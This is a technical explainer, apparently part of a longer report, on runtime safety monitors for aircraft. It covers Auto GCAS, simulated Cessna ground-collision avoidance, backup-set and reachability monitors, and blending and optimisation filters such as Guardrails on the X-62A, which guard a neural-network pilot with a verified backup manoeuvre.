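The US Navy has been slower to adopt automatic recovery. Its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets and EA-18G Growlers have a terrain system that warns the pilot and suggests an escape manoeuvre, but the pilot must fly it. In its budget request for 2026, the Navy acknowledged that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over the past two decades. In November 2025 it began looking for a supplier to connect the warning system's map computer to the flight controls. In April, Naval Aviation News (2026) reported on a test in which the automatic system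 took control seconds before the jet would have hit the ground and pulled it up. The article described the system as ready for the fleet. Installation on both types is now due to begin, according to a 2026 report in Aviation Week. AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the Marine Corps, Canada and Australia plan to fit the system to their own F/A-18s.

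### Protecting a Cessna in simulation

Accidents in private and other non-commercial flying killed 414 people in the United States in 2019. A study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, tested whether a similar system could protect a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* that such systems could save about 110 lives a year.

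NASA had developed the software for drones. Once a second it predicts three recovery paths: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It triggers a recovery only when the last usable path comes within 50 feet (15 metres) of the ground. The researchers added an autopilot to fly the recoveries and ran 64,493 simulated flights over terrain in southern California, about half of it flat and half mountainous. They varied speed, bank, wind and other conditions, and used a second autopilot to fly the aircraft towards the ground.

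The system detected danger and ordered a recovery in 49,804 of these flights, but in 771 of them the climb failed to clear the ground and the aircraft crashed. The protection rate of 98.45 per cent is therefore a share of the recoveries, not of all the simulated flights. The monitor missed only one danger, and the researchers excluded that case because the aircraft had started too close to the terrain.

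Many of these crashes happened in high mountains or near the stalling speed. Thin air reduces engine power, clearing a steep slope requires a steep climb, and an aircraft close to its stall has no spare speed to convert into height. Airspeed and angle of attack were both clearly related to how much clearance the aircraft kept from the ground, while wind speed made almost no difference.

Inaccurate path prediction was part of the problem. Left-turning recoveries failed in 3.4 per cent of cases and right-turning ones in 1.2 per cent. Separate tests had already shown that the predicted path was least accurate in left turns and for heavily loaded aircraft, with sideways errors of up to about 200 feet beyond the allowed uncertainty. All 64,493 flights carried only a 180-pound pilot and 120 pounds of fuel, so the protection rate for a full Cessna could well be lower.

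### Nuisance activations and the cost of caution

A system can easily provide good protection by taking over early, so the researchers also tested the software on data from real flights. They used position reports that Cessna 172s broadcast near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021, covering 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours. For each moment, they calculated whether the software would have taken over.

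The system would have activated at least once in 34 per cent of the flights, and 6,757 times in all, or about twice per flight hour. Most of these activations came near runways, particularly when student pilots practised landing and taking off again without stopping. A sudden climb just before touchdown could itself be dangerous.

The software already ignored the ground inside a rectangle around each known runway. In the data for March, this cut the number of activations from 3,482 to 1,819. Many of the remaining activations occurred just outside the rectangles, and the researchers suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of the nearest airstrip instead. However, the system would then also ignore a real danger in that area.

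These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The aircraft reported their position only about once a second, so the researchers had to reconstruct the bank angle, and they had no wind data. Some activations came from false altitude reports, and a few were justified, as when a pilot practised emergency landings away from any runway. In 53 test flights by LeClair and colleagues, a system using NASA's software produced few nuisance activations, even near airports. But those flights totalled only 61 hours and exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

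The design is cautious in several ways, which adds to the number of needless takeovers. The software's compressed terrain map is deliberately never lower than its source data, and over the test area it was typically about 15 feet too high. The software also tended to predict recovery paths lower than the ones the aircraft flew. As a result, most simulated recoveries cleared the ground by more than the intended 50 feet. Correcting these errors would allow later takeovers, but it would also remove a margin that may have saved some of the simulated aircraft.

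LeClair and colleagues distinguish nuisance activations, in which the system works as designed but acts too early, from erroneous ones, which might come from a gross error in the terrain map. An erroneous climb can create a danger where there was none. To weigh such harm against the benefit, they use a risk ratio:

(collisions outside the system's scope + failed rescues + collisions the system causes) / collisions without the system.

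Suppose a fleet would have 100 ground collisions without the system. With it, 10 still happen in conditions where the system is switched off, the system fails to prevent 1.4 of the other 90, and it causes 2 new ones. The total is 13.4 collisions instead of 100, a ratio of 0.13. Because a failed rescue leaves the pilot no worse off than having no system, LeClair and colleagues would accept a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. For activations that create a new collision risk, they propose limits of 1 in 10,000 near airports and 1 in 100,000 en route. These limits assume that a pilot receives an alert and can disconnect the system.

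With an AI pilot, a failed rescue counts against the design because the AI caused the danger. The earlier network makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 hours. If its backup failed as often as in the Cessna simulations, the aircraft would crash about once in 65,000 hours. Light aircraft with human pilots have a fatal accident, from any cause, about once in 100,000 hours. A protection rate that would save many lives among human pilots would therefore be too low for this network.

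### Why heavy aircraft need several escape paths

A fighter can roll upright and pull up almost anywhere, but a loaded transport often cannot climb over the mountain in front of it. Burns suggested that a C-130, for example, might do better to turn away.

If the cargo drone described earlier has a climb as its only backup, it has to start climbing 5.7 kilometres before the ridge, which is nearly two minutes' flying. Even if the decision component was going to turn the drone away, the backup would take over long before it needed to. With open country to one side, a 45-degree banked turn would take the drone clear in a few hundred metres, so adding the turn as a second backup allows a much later takeover.

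The US Air Force Test Pilot School tried this idea on a Learjet in Project Have ESCAPE. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) describes an algorithm that continuously predicts several escape paths from the aircraft's current state. It does not intervene while at least one path is clear of terrain. When all of them would hit the terrain, it selects the path with the longest time to collision. The predictions need a safety margin so that the chosen path is still flyable when the algorithm selects it.

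The team tested one version with three paths (straight ahead and a level turn to either side) and another with five, which added a climbing turn to either side. The Learjet flew the manoeuvres against a stored terrain model, so a wrong choice could not cause a crash. The flights therefore tested how closely a real aircraft followed the predicted paths, but not what happens when the terrain model is wrong.

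Trombetta compared both versions with a mathematically optimal escape, which takes too long to compute in flight. He concluded that three paths are enough if all three include a climb. NASA's software for the Cessna uses this set of manoeuvres. In simulations, only 598 of its 49,804 recoveries were straight climbs, and 84 per cent of all recoveries went to the right. Left and right turns should be about equally common over varied terrain, so this imbalance suggests a bias in the software.

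The flight tests showed that a heavy aircraft's backup needs more than extra paths. Trombetta recommends adapting the start of each manoeuvre to the aircraft's current state and controlling the climb angle more precisely. The software should also keep checking the terrain during the escape, which matters more for a transport than for a fighter because a slow climb or turn takes the aircraft over much more ground before it is safe.

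### Crashes that Auto GCAS cannot prevent

Some crashes fall outside the system's scope by design. A system that pulled up whenever the ground came close would make landing impossible, so designers may disable it when the landing gear is down. LeClair and colleagues count collisions with the gear down as ones the system cannot prevent. They also would not require a light aircraft's system to recover an aircraft that is already out of control. The pull-up works only if the wings and control surfaces respond normally, so a spinning aircraft would first need a different manoeuvre.

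Auto GCAS does not monitor traffic, so its pull-up could steer the aircraft into another one. Collisions with other aircraft account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses, according to AFRL. In 2017, AFRL flight-tested a combined system for avoiding both ground and mid-air collisions, but could not put it into service because there was no suitable encrypted data link between the aircraft.

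## Calculating the last moment at which the backup can still succeed

How late the monitor can switch to the backup depends on the backup's performance, as the height-loss formula for the pull-up showed. The monitor therefore has to predict the backup's recovery.

A simpler rule, which switches to the backup when the aircraft's predicted path under the decision component crosses a limit, can switch too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a toy example. A system can move from its starting state to a second state that breaks no limit, but every move from there leads to a crash, including the backup's. A monitor that predicts only one move ahead would allow the first move. Predicting further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the crash may come later still.

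The remedy is to keep the aircraft inside the safe set, or inside a part of it that the aircraft never leaves while the backup is in control. Miller and colleagues call either one a recoverable set.

This stricter rule also forbids some flights that would have ended well. The decision component might steer the aircraft into a state from which the backup cannot recover, and then steer it out again unaided. The researchers count this as lost performance, which is hard to avoid because allowing such flights means relying on the unproven component to recover the aircraft.

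### Simulating the backup before it is needed

An aircraft's complete recoverable set is difficult to compute. The backup set method, which Singletary and colleagues used on the X-62A, instead tests one state at a time by simulating the backup manoeuvre from that state.

The designer first writes the limits as a function h of the aircraft's state x, so that h(x) ≥ 0 whenever the aircraft is within them. For an altitude floor, h can be the height above the floor. With several limits, each has its own function and h is the smallest of their values, so it turns negative as soon as the aircraft breaks any limit.

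The designer then chooses a backup set, which is a small set of states, all within the limits, in which the backup can keep the aircraft indefinitely. A second function, h_b, is zero or positive inside this set. A multirotor drone can stop and hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) uses level circles for a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, with centres far enough from a geofence that the aircraft never crosses it.

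In flight, the monitor simulates the next T seconds under the backup. If φ(θ, x) is the state that the aircraft would reach after θ seconds, the monitor calculates

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min h(φ(θ, x)) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ T }.

The first term shows whether the simulated flight ends in the backup set. The second is the smallest margin to any limit along the way. The states with h_I(x) ≥ 0 form the implicit safe set, called implicit because nobody has to work out its boundary.

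Suppose T is 10 seconds, the present state passes the test, and the backup takes over. Three seconds later, the aircraft is where the simulation predicted. A new 10-second simulation from there would begin by repeating the last seven seconds of the old one, which stay within the limits and end in the backup set. The backup can hold the aircraft in that set for the remaining three seconds, so the new state also passes the test. The same argument applies at every later moment, so a 10-second simulation can show that the aircraft stays safe indefinitely.

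Hobbs and colleagues apply the test one step ahead. The monitor calculates the state that the decision component's next command would lead to and simulates the backup from there. If that state passes the test, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over from the present state, which passed the test one step earlier.

### A worked example with an altitude floor

An aircraft is *z* metres above an altitude floor and sinking at *w* metres per second. Its backup accelerates it upward at *a* metres per second squared until it stops sinking, then holds that height. Hobbs and colleagues solve the same problem for a car braking in front of a wall.

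The limit function is h = z, and the backup set contains every state at or above the floor in which the aircraft is not sinking. After θ seconds of the pull-up, the height is z − wθ + aθ²/2. It is lowest after w/a seconds, when the aircraft has lost w²/(2a). If the simulation covers at least that time, the state is in the safe set when

z ≥ w²/(2a).

With a sink rate of 10 metres per second and an upward acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a pull of about 1.5 g, the aircraft recovers in two seconds and loses 10 metres of height. At twice the sink rate, it loses 40 metres. For shallow dives, these figures agree with the arc term in the earlier formula for the height lost in a pull-up.

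The simpler rule also fails here. A monitor that projects the current descent one second ahead switches to the backup 10 metres above the floor when the sink rate is 10 metres per second, which is just enough height to recover. At 20 metres per second it switches at 20 metres, and the aircraft ends up 20 metres below the floor. Looking two seconds ahead would prevent this, but in a gentle descent of 2 metres per second the monitor would then take over at 4 metres, ten times the height the backup needs.

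The simulation of the backup must also be long enough for the aircraft to reach the backup set. If T were only one second, the aircraft sinking at 10 metres per second would still be sinking at 5 metres per second when the simulation ended. It would not have reached the backup set, so the monitor would call the backup at any height. Too short a simulation makes the monitor overcautious but not unsafe.

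### Adding delay, sensor error and wind

The 10-metre threshold assumes an instant reaction, perfect measurements and still air. Each row of the table includes the allowances from the rows above it.

| Allowance added | Trigger threshold above the floor |
|---|---|
| None | 10 m |
| Half a second of delay before the pull-up | 15 m |
| Height reading up to 5 m too high | 20 m |
| Sink-rate reading up to 1 m/s too low | 23 m |
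| Downdraught of 2 m/s | 28 m |
| Decision component pushes down at 5 m/s² during the delay | 36 m |

With a delay of t seconds, a height error e and a downward push b, the threshold is

e + w′t + bt²/2 + (w′ + bt)²/(2a),

where w′ is the measured sink rate plus the allowances for its error and for the downdraught. An error in height adds the same amount in every descent, while an error in sink rate costs more the faster the aircraft is sinking. The last row matters because the monitor cannot assume that a failing component will hold a steady descent until the backup takes over. The total is cautious, since all the worst cases would rarely coincide.

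A monitor can simulate a tube of possible recoveries that covers every expected disturbance, and require the whole tube to stay within the limits, instead of adding allowances one by one. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a computer checks the simulated path only at separate points, so the aircraft could cross a limit between them. The effect is small in this example, where checking points half a second apart could make the monitor overestimate the lowest height by about 16 centimetres.

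An aircraft approaching a geofence needs most of its margin for the turn. Slagel and colleagues proved that a fixed-wing aircraft stays inside if the zone between the threshold and the fence is as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus two turn radii. They call this bound generous. For the cargo drone, flying at 50 metres per second with 45 degrees of roll and a check every half second, it gives a width of 535 metres. Only 25 of those metres are flown between checks, so checking more often would save very little. The proof assumes that the aircraft turns at its full rate immediately. If the drone rolls at 20 degrees per second, it needs more than two seconds to reach 45 degrees and flies more than 100 metres in that time.

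Wind can also push the aircraft off its path after the backup has taken over. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surrounds the planned recovery path with a tube of radius r. Inside the tube, the backup closes the gap to the path at a speed of γ times the gap, which is γr at the edge. The aircraft stays in the tube if the disturbance pushes it outward at a speed d no greater than γr, and it eventually settles within d/γ of the path. With a radius of 20 metres and a γ of 0.5 per second, the backup can resist a drift of up to 10 metres per second, and a drift of 4 metres per second would eventually leave the aircraft within 8 metres of the path. This example is simplified to use metres, whereas the paper's measure of distance can combine errors in position and speed.

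Berrueta and colleagues criticise backup set methods because the test shows only whether a state is safe, not how fast the aircraft returns to the path. Their own method outperformed such filters in simulated quadrotor flight past uncertain obstacles. It also repeatedly recovered a full-size racing car at the limit of its grip in the rain. The method needs no proof about the decision component, but it uses a prediction of that component's behaviour to decide when to switch to the backup. If the component is a neural network, that prediction may be the least reliable part of the method.

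A worst-case position estimate can also help the decision component. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of using such an estimate when satellite navigation is poor. Giving it to the learned policy that keeps small drones apart reduced near mid-air collisions by 90 per cent. Using it to restrict the policy's commands brought no measurable improvement, because the restriction checked only one step ahead and blocked avoidance manoeuvres that take several steps. This result is therefore not evidence against monitors that simulate a full recovery.

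### Calculating the threshold on the ground or in flight

Engineers can calculate the safe set on the ground and store it, so the onboard computer does little more than look up the result. This works well for a few variables. A grid with 100 values for height and 100 for sink rate has 10,000 points. The X-62A model has eight variables, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 10 million billion points. Engineers can instead fit a simple shape inside the true safe set, but the monitor then takes over in some states from which the backup could still have recovered. Engineers also have to repeat the calculation when the aircraft or its surroundings change.

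*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses reachability, which calculates the states the aircraft can get to, on a problem with few variables. The method limits a learned controller to actions that the calculation allows. In one simulated recovery, the controller brought the aircraft back into its safety box. This demonstrates the method but is little evidence of how often it would work.

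Simulating the backup in flight avoids the large grid, since the monitor tests only the states the aircraft is about to enter. A new obstacle requires only a change to the map. However, prediction errors grow as the simulated flight gets longer. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a larger backup set takes more work on the ground but allows a shorter simulation in the air.

The backup does not have to find a good recovery every time, because the aircraft can follow the last one that passed the test. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), a method for urban air traffic, similarly builds complete candidate plans. Each plan follows the normal path until a chosen switch time, then follows a backup path that ends in a backup set.

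### Learning when to switch

Some researchers train the switch that triggers the backup. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box around its planned route. Its backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, so the drone could not return to normal flight. They set the random winds so that the drone without the backup left the box on about a quarter of its flights.

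The simulator used more than 250 variables, but the switch used only nine: the distance to the edge of the box in three directions, the drone's speed in three directions, the wind in two, and whether the parachute was already open. It gave each variable a learned weight and added up the results. The researchers chose this simple form because the switch itself has to be verifiable, which rules out a deep neural network.

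During training, the switch lost one point if the drone left the box and α points if the parachute was opened. Opening the parachute therefore gives a better expected score roughly when the chance of leaving the box would otherwise exceed α. With α at 0.1, that threshold would be about 10 per cent. The switch balances safety against finished missions and does not guarantee that the drone stays inside the box.

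At first, the drone opened its parachute on every flight, because learning by trial requires occasional random actions and a flight contains hundreds or thousands of decisions. If the switch opened the parachute at random in 1 per cent of decisions, fewer than 1 in 100 flights of 500 decisions would finish. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting the training with flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

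That rule also served as the baseline. At every rate of parachute openings, the learned switch kept the drone inside the box more often. The results appear only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The baseline was also weak, because it ignored both speed and wind. A calculated stopping distance would have used both, and might have done as well as the learned switch. The parachute model also added drag only in the vertical direction, so it is unreliable for estimating how far the wind would carry the drone sideways.

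Miller and colleagues instead made the penalty for breaking a limit larger than any possible gain. The network earned one point for each step in which the decision component stayed in control. For flights of up to 400 steps, their formula and settings gave a penalty of nearly 1,500 points per violation. They proved that if the best possible switching policy has a total score of zero or more, it is safe and makes the most use of the decision component. Training may not find this policy, so the evidence that their trained networks are safe comes from tests.

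The tests compared the learned monitor with a reachability monitor, which calculates all the states that the decision component might reach within a set time. The percentages in the table are averages over 100 simulated runs with random settings, and the computing times come from separate runs.

| Scenario | Decision component in control: reachability | Decision component in control: learned | Time per decision: reachability | Time per decision: learned |
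|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 19.5% | 65.3% | 5 ms | 4 ms |
| Vehicle following a leader in a plane | 7.4% | 56.6% | 40 ms | 3 ms |
| The same with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% | 97 ms | 3 ms |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% | 193 ms | 4 ms |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 53.8% | 46.8% | 876 ms | 6 ms |

Neither monitor allowed a violation in these runs, but a hundred runs without a failure show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. The reachability monitor left the decision component in control for longer in two scenarios, but it also left a smaller safety margin. In the separate run with four aircraft, its shortest time to collision was about 1 millisecond, compared with 212 milliseconds for the learned monitor. The reachability monitor's computing time of 876 milliseconds would also add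 to the delay, and an aircraft sinking at 10 metres per second would lose almost 9 metres of height in that time.

In the separate runs, the reachability monitor allowed one limit violation and a simpler simulation-based monitor allowed two, all in the car scenario. This is odd because the researchers used a recoverable set only in that scenario, and it should have prevented any violation. The altered starting positions may have been outside that set. In the other scenarios, the baselines switched when the predicted path of the decision component reached a forbidden state, a rule that the toy example shows to be unsafe. The experiments therefore show that a learned switch can outperform that rule, but not that it can outperform a monitor that simulates the backup.

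The learned monitors are also hard to verify because they have between 500,000 and 2.1 million parameters, so using one to guard an unproven network adds a second unproven network. Engineers could add a verified threshold as a fallback, but then the learned monitor could only trigger takeovers earlier than the threshold would.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee holds only for the aircraft as modelled. The X-62A's model is a point mass with no angle of attack and no wind, and its load factor follows the command with a simple lag. The real response is more complicated, and in the flight tests the measured load factor overshot its limits by fractions of a g. The overshoot did no harm, but if the real pull-up built more slowly than the modelled one, an aircraft sinking at 10 metres per second would lose an extra metre of altitude for every tenth of a second of delay.

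It also holds only for the chosen backup, and only if the aircraft flies it as well as the designer assumed. If ice on the wings reduced the drone's pull from 1.5 g to 1.4 g, the basic recovery in the example would need almost 13 metres instead of 10. Even when a state fails the test, a different manoeuvre might still save the aircraft.

The calculation covers only the limits that the designer wrote into h. If separate monitors enforce separate limits, their recoveries can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent threat first and might cross a geofence while avoiding the ground. Designers also deliberately disable some protection in situations other than landing. For example, Auto GCAS does not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at excessive angles of attack or at very low speed.

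### The cost of switching early or late

If the backup takes over too late, the aircraft crosses the limit, and if the limit is the ground, it crashes. The harm from switching too early depends on the backup. An unnecessary climb may take a few seconds and carries some risk, while an unnecessary parachute deployment ends the mission. A designer should therefore accept fewer false alarms when the backup is a parachute than when it is a climb.

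Pilots also turn off systems that bother them, as they did with the F-16's older warnings. Auto GCAS therefore has a second mode, described by Hobbs and colleagues, with smaller buffers than the normal mode. Pilots can select it for low flying, but it gives less protection.

Improving the backup is safer than shrinking the buffers. On the X-62A, the protection activated relatively far from the altitude floor, and Singletary and colleagues suggest improving the backup manoeuvre as one remedy. In the worked example with every allowance included, pulling 2 g instead of 1.5 g would lower the threshold from 36 metres to 24. Halving the delay would lower it to 29 metres, and a perfect height sensor would lower it to 31.

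## Blending the backup with the AI's commands

A monitor that can only switch gives the decision component either full control or none. This works well when the aircraft is diving at a hillside, but less well when a properly working neural network has a task that keeps the aircraft near a limit, such as following a target along the edge of a restricted area. The backup may take over, turn the aircraft away and return control, then take over again seconds later. Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues tested on the X-62A, avoids these abrupt changes by giving the backup a growing share of control as the aircraft nears a limit.

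### The blending rule

The aircraft receives a weighted average of two commands:

k = (1 − λ)·k_desired + λ·k_backup, with λ = exp(−β·max(0, h)).

Here k_desired is the decision component's command, k_backup is the backup's, and λ is the backup's share, between 0 and 1. The margin h, taken from the backup set method, is the smallest clearance the aircraft would have if the backup took over now. For example, if an aircraft is 140 metres above its floor and would lose 40 metres in the pull-up, h is 100 metres. The constant β sets how close to the limit the aircraft must come before the backup's share becomes large.

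Suppose a network commands 0.5 g, which bends the flight path downward, while the backup commands a pull of 1.5 g.

| Margin | Backup's share (β = 0.01 per metre) | Blended command | Backup's share (β = 0.02 per metre) | Blended command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 5% | 0.55 g | 0.2% | 0.50 g |
| 100 m | 37% | 0.87 g | 14% | 0.64 g |
| 0 m | 100% | 1.50 g | 100% | 1.50 g |

If neither command changes, the aircraft can settle into level flight at the height where the blended command equals 1 g. This happens where the two commands have equal weight, which is 69 metres above the floor with the smaller β and 35 metres above it with the larger one.

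This balance exists only if the backup pushes away from the limit. A backup that only held height would command 1 g, and any mix of 0.5 g and 1 g is less than 1 g, so the aircraft would keep sinking until it reached the floor. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about an earlier version of the method. That version stopped a piloted drone at a geofence from more than 100 kilometres per hour, using a 10-gram microcontroller.

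The blend provably keeps the aircraft inside the safe set. At zero margin, λ is 1 and the backup has complete control. The margin changes continuously, so the aircraft must reach zero margin before it can leave the set, and from there the backup can keep it inside. This holds for any network command within the aircraft's input limits, which a clamp can enforce. If both commands lie between 0.2 and 4 g, so does every mix of them.

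### Solving for the smallest safe correction

Blending moves the command towards the backup's even where a smaller change would be enough. An optimisation filter instead looks, at every instant, for the safe command closest to the desired one. In the notation of *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), it chooses the command u that minimises

‖u_desired − u‖²

while meeting every safety condition. The condition is often a control barrier function, which limits how fast the margin may shrink, for example to dh/dt ≥ −γh. With γ at 0.1 per second, an aircraft may approach a fence at 100 metres per second from 1,000 metres away, but only at 10 metres per second from 100 metres.

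The filter's behaviour depends heavily on how the designer writes this condition. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an aircraft flying at about 160 metres per second. Their simplest filter used only position and velocity. It avoided another aircraft by accelerating and climbing, but at a vertical geofence it commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in mid-air, which satisfies the equations but is impossible for an aeroplane. Rolling affects velocity only indirectly, by changing how fast the aircraft turns, so the roll command did not appear in the safety condition and the filter did not turn the aircraft.

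A technique called backstepping corrects this. The filter first calculates a safe turn rate, then subtracts a penalty from the margin if the actual turn rate differs from it. Since rolling changes the turn rate, the filter can now use the roll command. In simulation, the aircraft climbed and turned left to avoid traffic, then turned right to fly along the geofence. Another version calculated only a safe velocity and left the existing flight controller to follow it. This simpler version also worked, but it needed larger control inputs.

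None of these filters guarantees that the aircraft can carry out its commands. Molnar and colleagues tuned the settings until the commands looked reasonable. They tried the backstepping filter in a detailed simulation of the X-62A with a neural network as the main controller. The network was holding the X-62A in level flight towards another aircraft, and the filter steered the X-62A clear. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing an AI pilot under a safety filter, but it simulated only one encounter, and the network was working normally.

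An optimisation filter can stay within input limits if its safety condition comes from the simulated backup recovery, but it must then calculate how a small change in each state variable would alter the whole recovery. For the eight-variable aircraft model in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, this requires solving 72 differential equations at every step, while blending needs only the eight that describe the recovery. The paper proposes a compromise that needs 24 equations. It keeps the weighted average but calculates λ instead of taking it from a fixed curve. For each point along the simulated recovery, the filter finds the smallest backup share that stops the margin from shrinking too fast, then applies the largest of these shares.

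In the paper's simulation, all three methods kept an aircraft inside a geofence while its main controller pushed it towards the boundary. With plain blending, λ jumped between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rocked from side to side, but with the other two methods it followed the fence smoothly. Singletary, Swann and colleagues had found the opposite in a simulated pendulum, where the optimisation filter oscillated and the blend did not. Both comparisons depend on hand-picked settings, so they do not show that either method is inherently steadier. Optimisation is clearly better for moving along a boundary, because blending weakens the whole command, including the harmless part parallel to the fence.

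Either kind of filter can also disturb the controller whose output it changes. Many controllers add up past errors and increase their commands until the error disappears. If a filter limits the command, the sum keeps growing, and the controller overshoots when the filter stops intervening. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection*, therefore correct the target given to the controller instead of its output. Guardrails similarly adjusts the requested load factor and roll rate on the X-62A, while the aircraft's own control system still moves the control surfaces. However, an AI pilot that responds to its own past errors could still build up excessive commands while Guardrails is limiting them.

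### Guardrails on the X-62A

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Guardrails completed 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The results appeared in March 2026. A human pilot, not an AI, supplied the unsafe commands and was told to try to break the limits. The limits covered load factor, altitude and position, alone and in combination.

The backup was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. In the altitude test, the floor was at 18,700 feet and the ceiling at 22,700 feet (about 5,700 and 6,900 metres). A level turn stays within both altitude limits and takes the aircraft away from a geofence. A climb away from the floor could have exceeded the ceiling, and it would not have kept the aircraft behind a geofence. A level turn needs a load factor of 1/cos φ at roll angle φ, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 3.9 g at 75 degrees, just within the 4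 g limit used in the tests. But the turn is slow. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of roll, it takes about 37 seconds, and the monitor has to simulate all of it.

In the altitude test, the pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. The backup's share never reached 100 per cent, so the pilot always had some control. That share fell quickly to zero when the pilot steered away from the ceiling.

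In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the fence. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the fence, then held that course for about 25 seconds while the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side. During that time the backup had almost complete control.

The combined tests were harder. In one, the pilot descended towards the fence and the floor at the same time. Guardrails rolled the aircraft to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g, which turned it away from the fence and kept it above the floor. In another, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees, returned control when the pilot turned away, and intervened again when the pilot swung back towards the fence. When the pilot then pulled hard to climb away from the floor, it allowed the climb but capped the command at 4 g. The longest test lasted ten minutes and included several attempts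 to break the limits.

In the flights, the aircraft also exceeded the load-factor limit by small amounts. Guardrails enforced this limit by clamping the command, so the overshoots were not a failure of blending. A slightly tighter clamp would prevent them.

When the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down because the backup's share kept rising and falling. Giving the backup more authority near the limit would steady the aircraft, but it would further reduce the pilot's control, which the designers wanted to preserve. A stronger backup manoeuvre might reduce both the bouncing and the early activation above the floor.

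In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which Singletary and colleagues suggest preventing with limits on pitch and angle of attack. The loss of speed may be the most serious flaw, because Guardrails did not control airspeed. A slower aircraft can pull fewer g, so it might be unable to fly the turn that the guarantee depends on.

The tests are good evidence that blending works on a real jet against a determined human pilot, but an AI's commands could change faster or fail in stranger ways. In the earlier AI dogfights, the safety pilots could disengage the AI but never had to, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, describes a monitor on the same aircraft that hands control to a human if the aircraft leaves a "sandbox" smaller than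 its true limits. Both protections switch control entirely to a human instead of blending commands. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the X-62A was flying AI tests again in April 2026. It could therefore also be used to test Guardrails against an AI.

### When to switch instead

Blending assumes that the decision component's command is still partly worth following. If the network has failed and its output is meaningless, following part of it may be worse than ignoring it. With the smaller β in the example, the network still supplies 63 per cent of the command at a margin of 100 metres.

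The guarantee does not fully answer this objection. It holds for any command within the limits, but it ensures only that the aircraft will not cross them. If the network fails and commands 0.2 g indefinitely, the blend can settle into level flight about 49 metres above the floor and stay there. If the height reading were 50 metres too high, the aircraft would actually be below the floor. The failed network therefore keeps the aircraft close to the limit, where an error in the model or the sensors does the most harm. A full switch would let the backup fly the aircraft to a safer height.

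If the network's output jumps between 0.2 and 4 g, the blend at 100 metres still passes on jumps of 2.4 g, which the guarantee permits although they could injure people on board. A missing value could disable the blend altogether, even at the limit, where the backup should have full control, because zero times "not a number" is still "not a number" in standard computer arithmetic. The input checks have to catch such values before the blending starts.

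Some commands also make no sense when mixed. The average of a left turn and an equal right turn is straight flight, so an aircraft heading for a fence would keep flying toward it until the backup's share exceeded half. A backup parachute cannot be blended with the AI's commands because it cannot be partly deployed.

Small corrections can also disrupt a learned plan, as happened with the one-step filter in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. When the filter gave the most weight to closing speed, the drones did worse than with no filter. This is only indirect evidence about blending, because the filter did not blend, but blending also changes commands without taking account of the plan behind them. The study's more successful method corrected the policy's inputs, but it had no formal guarantee.

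Switching also makes verification simpler, because only verified software flies the aircraft after a takeover. With blending, unverified commands influence the flight until the margin reaches zero. In ground-collision avoidance, blending would also alter the commands of a pilot who was flying low on purpose. Auto GCAS avoids this by waiting to take over until an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

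A designer can combine the two methods. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes filters that correct commands from "reversionary" systems, which switch to another controller when the first behaves unacceptably. On an aircraft, blending could restrain a working network's commands near a limit, while a separate monitor could disconnect a network whose output was invalid, frozen or erratic. The monitor may need several seconds to tell a frozen output from a steady command, and blending would keep the aircraft within its limits until then.

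## Recoveries other than a climb

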